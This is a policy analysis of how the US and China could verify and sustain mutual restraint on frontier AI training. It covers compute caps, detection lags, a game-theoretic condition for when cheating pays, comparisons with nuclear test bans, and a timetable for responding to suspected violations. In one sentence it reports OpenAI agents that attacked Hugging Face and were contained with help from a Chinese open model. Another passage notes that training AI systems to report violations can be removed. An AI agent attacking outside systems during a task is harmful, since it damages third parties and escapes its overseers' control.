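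The two governments would also have to decide whether to publish how their checks work. Independent experts can find flaws in a published method, but so can anyone planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues lean towards publishing some methods and keeping others secret. Secrecy would be awkward for demonstrative verification, which depends on outsiders being able to follow the evidence.

Even a list of data centres is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets for bombs or hackers. The third round of the exchange sketched earlier relies on published lists. Building permits and projects like Epoch AI's have already made much of the American list public. China would therefore give away more than America by publishing its own, as Khrushchev thought he would by admitting inspectors.

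Scher warns that governments could use some checks for political repression at home or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest with methods aimed at people, such as software that records everything researchers do on their computers. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more useful, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better ones because of what else governments might do with them.

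### Smaller runs and research that leaves no trace

How easily a rival can detect a violation depends on where the cap is. Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals for strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the lowest cap in 90 days would take about 430 H100s running at 30 percent utilization, and reaching the highest would take about 430,000. A building with 430 chips looks like any other from above, while a site with 430,000 would be very hard to hide. But a cap that high would leave developers free to do much of what they want.

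A cap also gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 43,000 chips for 90 days and about 50 MW. At Barnett's slowest rate of improvement, threefold a year, a developer could reach the same capability with about 14,000 chips after one year and fewer than 5,000 after two. The smaller of those runs would use less than 10 MW, the level below which satellite images are not much help. At the fastest rate he cited, a developer would need only about 700 chips after one year. This is another reason to prefer caps that last for months.

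The research behind these improvements is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips, which would draw about 10 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

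Some AI research needs a lot of computing power, because ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations help only at large scale. A secret laboratory would therefore eventually want to use a large cluster. If inspectors were already reviewing the code that runs on large clusters, they could look for methods that nobody had published or declared.

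This would not help much during a six-month cap on training runs, because research could continue. Both sides could spend the six months on small experiments and use the results as soon as the cap expired. To prevent that, they would have to limit the research itself, and the evidence would have to come mainly from people. Scher lists 28 possible methods and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising against secret projects. For companies that have declared their work, he prefers automated reviews of their code and what their AI models are doing.

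He also guesses that if an international agreement made some research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Unilateral restraint would not have this effect unless governments also changed their own laws, because a researcher who ignored a company's voluntary pledge would risk losing a job but not going to prison.

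AI may make whistleblowing less effective. Whistleblowing works because a frontier project needs hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems took over most of the research, a handful of trusted managers could run a secret project, and Scher notes that copies of an AI model are much harder to find than human researchers. Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems could be trained to report violations, but a determined cheater could remove that training. Governments that want to rely on whistleblowers would do better to set up reporting channels while companies still need large research teams.

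## When cheating pays, and how AI differs from the nuclear cases

A government has to catch a cheating rival before the rival gains more from cheating than it will lose when the restraint ends. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states have no authority above them, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Restraint therefore lasts only while each side expects to do better by continuing it.

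### The condition

The repeated game described earlier leads to a general condition for when cheating pays. Each month of mutual restraint is worth R to a side, and each month when both race is worth P. A month of racing in secret while the rival still holds back is worth T. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point that arrives next month, so a side with δ = 0.9 values that point at 0.9 today. L is the number of months between the start of cheating and the rival's return to racing.

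A side that always holds back gets R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets T for L months and P in every later month, which comes to [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good whenever

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains each month over holding back, and the bottom is how much its monthly payoff falls once the rival responds. With the scores used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the fraction is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, restraint is the better choice only if the lag is six months or less, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. Restraint is worth 30 points in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-month lag and 30.9 with a seven-month lag. If δ is 0.8, the lag can be at most three months.

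The longest safe lag also depends on the payoffs:

| Situation | T | R | P | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest lag if δ = 0.9 | Longest lag if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 months | 3 months |
| A secret lead is worth more | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Restraint is worth more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 13 months | 6 months |
| An open race is more dangerous | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.25 | 13 months | 6 months |

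Two governments that are afraid of an open race can therefore manage with much slower detection than two that mostly want to win.

In practice, the time it takes to detect cheating varies. If the chance of catching a cheat is the same every month, then with the original scores it must be at least 11 percent to deter cheating when δ is 0.9, and at least 25 percent when δ is 0.8. The invented 39 percent chance for the three combined methods in the earlier example would be enough in both cases, but the 10 percent chance of finding a hidden site that only the weakest method covers would not be enough in either.

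Gan also finds that deterrence does not require near-certain detection. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of being caught before it catches up is enough to deter the follower. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that cares about stopping cheaters as well as deterring them would want a much higher chance of detection.

There is some laboratory evidence that people cooperate when the other side can respond quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), pairs of volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time and could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. But in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), volunteers were told that they were playing a computer that would punish any cheating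 for ever, as the formula assumes, and only 1 to 3 percent behaved exactly as the theory predicts. The formula is therefore better at showing which changes make cheating more tempting than at predicting what a government will do.

### When a short lead could be decisive

The discount factor, δ, reflects both a government's impatience and how likely it thinks the contest is to continue. If AI could give one side a lead so large that the other could no longer respond, punishment might come too late. Suppose δ starts at 0.9 and the contest has a 10 percent chance of being settled each month. δ then falls to 0.81, and the longest safe lag falls from six months to three. With a 25 percent chance, the longest safe lag is one month. Above about 44 percent, even a response within a month would not deter cheating.

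A decisive lead would also make T much larger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds least to a side's chance of winning the race. This favours starting limits while both sides are still far from any decisive capability.

Restraint depends on what the governments believe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy already rests on the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first will dominate, and that either side might attack the other's data centres if it thought it was losing. Patell and Guest doubt that such dominance is possible, because the leading country would have to reduce the harm from its rival's retaliation to a tolerable level, which is very hard when the rival has nuclear weapons.

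Nobody has measured δ, but estimates of AI progress give a rough idea of how quickly the safe lag might shrink. Suppose the safe lag depends on how far a cheat can advance before the rival responds, so that doubling the speed of progress halves it. With the original scores and δ = 0.9, the exact limit is 6.6 months. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would reduce it to 3.3 months. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 times that Lorica reports gives limits between 6.0 and 2.3 months, and the figure of 1.4 times, which includes other companies' models, gives 4.7 months. These estimates concern well-specified tasks, so they are weak evidence of when a lead would become decisive.

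People who work in the industry disagree about that too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI now mostly lacks specialist know-how and experimentation, not intelligence, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thinks the next year will be very important. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, finds almost no evidence that AI can plan and build its own successors. δ may already be low if Wang is right, but it could stay high for years if *Iron Makes Iron* is right.

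The growth of computing power may matter more than this dispute. In Gan's main example, a pause can hold until month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. If AI took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists, the pause could hold only slightly longer, until month 19.1. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause could hold only until month 10.9.

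### Five differences from the nuclear cases

AI capability is still rising fast, whereas both superpowers' weapons programmes were levelling off at the time of the 1991 exchange, so a government that pauses AI gives up more. The pause also gets harder to police as both sides add chips, because the follower needs less time to catch up in secret. Suppose the two sides had agreed on a standard of detecting any violation within a year. In Gan's model, a follower that began cheating in month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months. If the leader discovered the cheating ten months after it began, detection would have met the standard, but the follower would already be ahead. Inspectors would have to detect violations faster as the pause went on.

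One side also leads in AI. The United States led in nuclear weapons in 1958 too, but by the 1980s each superpower had so many warheads that falling behind in testing did not threaten its survival. AI may not have a similar point at which more capability stops mattering. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA reported, so it has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it in second place.

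If China did catch up, restraint could become harder. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. When they are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, racing is the only stable outcome. Gan explains that between equals, any secret progress immediately puts the side that cheats ahead. A pause can work only if a small lead is not decisive. At the baseline cost of monitoring, a pause could never start if a six-month lead were decisive, but would last about a year if only a twelve-month lead were decisive.

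Governments controlled nuclear weapons, but private companies hold frontier AI technology, and they are racing each other as well as foreign rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race, and when it is high, only keeping pace with safety is stable. In between, either outcome is stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

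In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their internal AI models until release, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. OpenAI's three weeks of undisclosed training in October 2026 show how this could happen. Companies could also hide their models from their own governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about the risks but governments have the power to act. A government might therefore promise restraint without knowing whether its companies were keeping the promise, and its rival might punish it for a violation it had not ordered.

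The chips that train frontier models also serve civilian customers. The superpowers could stop testing bombs without closing any ordinary business, but shutting down AI chips would disrupt many businesses. The Cairo Review argues that American policy towards China already ignores what AI could do for healthcare and climate science. A limit therefore has to apply to how the chips are used, which is harder to check than whether they exist.

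But civilian demand also makes a training pause more affordable, because companies can sell the computing power they free up. Wang says Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants all AI companies to use most of their computing power for customers instead of for AI that improves itself. In Gan's model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader cuts this to 29 percent if it moves its research chips to safety work, but only to 71 percent if it gives them to customers. The 80 percent comes from a pessimistic scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the figures.

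Research continues during an AI pause. Weapons laboratories also kept working during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, but their designers eventually needed a test to know whether a new bomb worked. AI researchers can make much more progress with only a few chips, so the longer a pause lasted, the more a side that cheated would gain from its first large training run, and T in the formula would rise over time.

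Continued research also helps a pause last if some of it makes AI safer. Gan finds that if both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research and can check each other, the pause can hold until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The extra safety makes restraint more valuable, so both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring.

### The sceptics' case

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, welcomes talks with Beijing but opposes any limits on American AI companies. It argues that such limits put the side that honours them at a disadvantage to a side that does not. Its examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan withdrew and built without restrictions, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Limits on AI would be even harder to verify, because inspectors can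 measure a navy's tonnage but have no similar measure of an AI model's capability.

These examples are less damaging than they seem. Japan withdrew openly, which warned the other navies, and the R Street Institute accepts that the treaty appeared to work for about a decade. The United States had already given up biological weapons because it saw little use for them, so Soviet cheating did not deprive it of weapons it wanted. The point about tonnage is stronger, because even a full count of chips would not show what they are computing.

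Gan supports verified agreements, but the model also gives sceptics a better argument. In the model, if the leading country caps the monthly risk that its own AI may create while the follower races, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the global chance rises from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous AI. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

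Another objection, made by China Books Review and by MacCarthy and Schonander, is that serious talks have to wait until China's AI models match America's. The nuclear record does not support this, because the Soviet Union was behind the United States in weapons development when it signed the partial test ban in 1963. Waiting is also risky, because restraint between equals is harder to sustain in both models, and China Books Review itself warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI.

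### What supporters can answer

Supporters of graduated steps reply, correctly, that a small step risks little, but it does not automatically make cheating less tempting. Suppose that a limit is worth only 0.2 points a month, so that T = 3.2, R = 3 and P = 2.8. If the other side responds to cheating by dropping that limit alone, the fraction is still 0.5 and the longest safe lag is still six months. If cheating would also end a wider programme of cooperation, so that P falls to 1, the fraction is 0.09 and the lag can be as long as 22 months. A small step limits what a side loses if its rival cheats, but the rival has a much stronger reason to comply if it expects more cooperation later.

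Another reply is that accidents give both sides a reason to cooperate. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that a Chinese company's open model reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly improving AI could threaten human survival. The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

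Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is in each government's interest if both fear a loss of control enough. Their model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes that risk. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and this is a reason to check how much the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions.

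Beijing may be worried about AI but not about the race to build it. Smith (2026) argued in September, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, that China needed to become properly scared. The *Qiushi* article suggests that some Chinese officials are worried, but it does not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs thinks that Chinese companies believe human-level AI is coming but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously. Shared fear is therefore a better reason to expect cooperation on accidents than to expect a cap on training.

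Supporters also argue that a leader can accept the risk of moving first. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader's frozen models. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower could no longer learn from the leader, and its own research would be only about an eighth as fast.

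This is reassuring only if the follower is as weak as Gan assumes. Gan treats the follower's own research as equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, which seems low for China. The argument also assumes that only the final lead matters. If the follower could do serious harm while it was temporarily ahead, the leader's eventual victory would not help.

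Some Americans object to reassuring a rival at all. Patell and Guest respond that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making an attack less likely, and that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

### Answering a suspected violation

The time a government spends confirming a suspicion counts towards L, so its response has to be quick as well as fair. In Gan's example, the pause can hold until month 18.9 if the leader can restart at once, but only until month 14.8 if restarting takes a month and month 10.9 if it takes two.

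The timetable below is one possible compromise:

| Response | Time after the alarm | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in private | First two weeks | The rival does not answer, or its answer does not fit the evidence |
| Demand evidence about the suspected site | Next four weeks | The rival refuses, or the evidence confirms cheating |
| Reverse the latest step | After six weeks | The cheating continues |
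| End the restraint | After ten weeks | |

Because the restraint ends only after ten weeks, a safe lag of six months would leave about 16 weeks to raise the alarm, and a safe lag of three months would leave about three weeks. A government that expects a decisive lead soon could not risk such a slow response.

Asking the other government before reacting limits the harm from false alarms, and Xiao suggests emergency contact points for AI, which would give each government someone to ask. But the official who answers needs to know what happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their leading AI companies to report serious incidents.

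A demand for evidence should specify a site and a period, so that an honest rival can answer without opening all its data centres. A refusal would still not prove that the rival had cheated, because a company might want to protect its methods, or a government might want to hide a weakness, as Khrushchev did.

If the evidence is missing or damning, the government could drop its most recent limit, explain why and say what would make it restore the limit. This follows Osgood's rule of proportionate responses and leaves the rest of the exchange in place. Because reversing one step is a weak punishment, the government should announce at the start that cheating would also cancel future steps.

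The threat to resume also has to be believable. The United States was not ready to restart large nuclear tests in 1961, but AI companies could restart sooner because their chips and engineers would still be working. The bigger problem may be whether the leader would want to restart. If a race carried the 80 percent risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather stay paused, even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. In that scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. Fear of a race makes restraint more attractive, but it can also make the threat to punish cheating less believable. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the other side always punishes.

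An expiry date protects a government that is slow to detect cheating or reluctant to respond. If the pause ends before the follower could catch up, the leader keeps its lead even if it never discovers the violation. But a rival that cheats near the end may face no response before the pause expires, and if responses lag violations by six months, the same is true throughout a six-month pause. Deterrence then depends on the rival wanting the pause renewed, so each side should say in advance what evidence it will need before renewing and then, unlike Eisenhower in 1959, insist on it.
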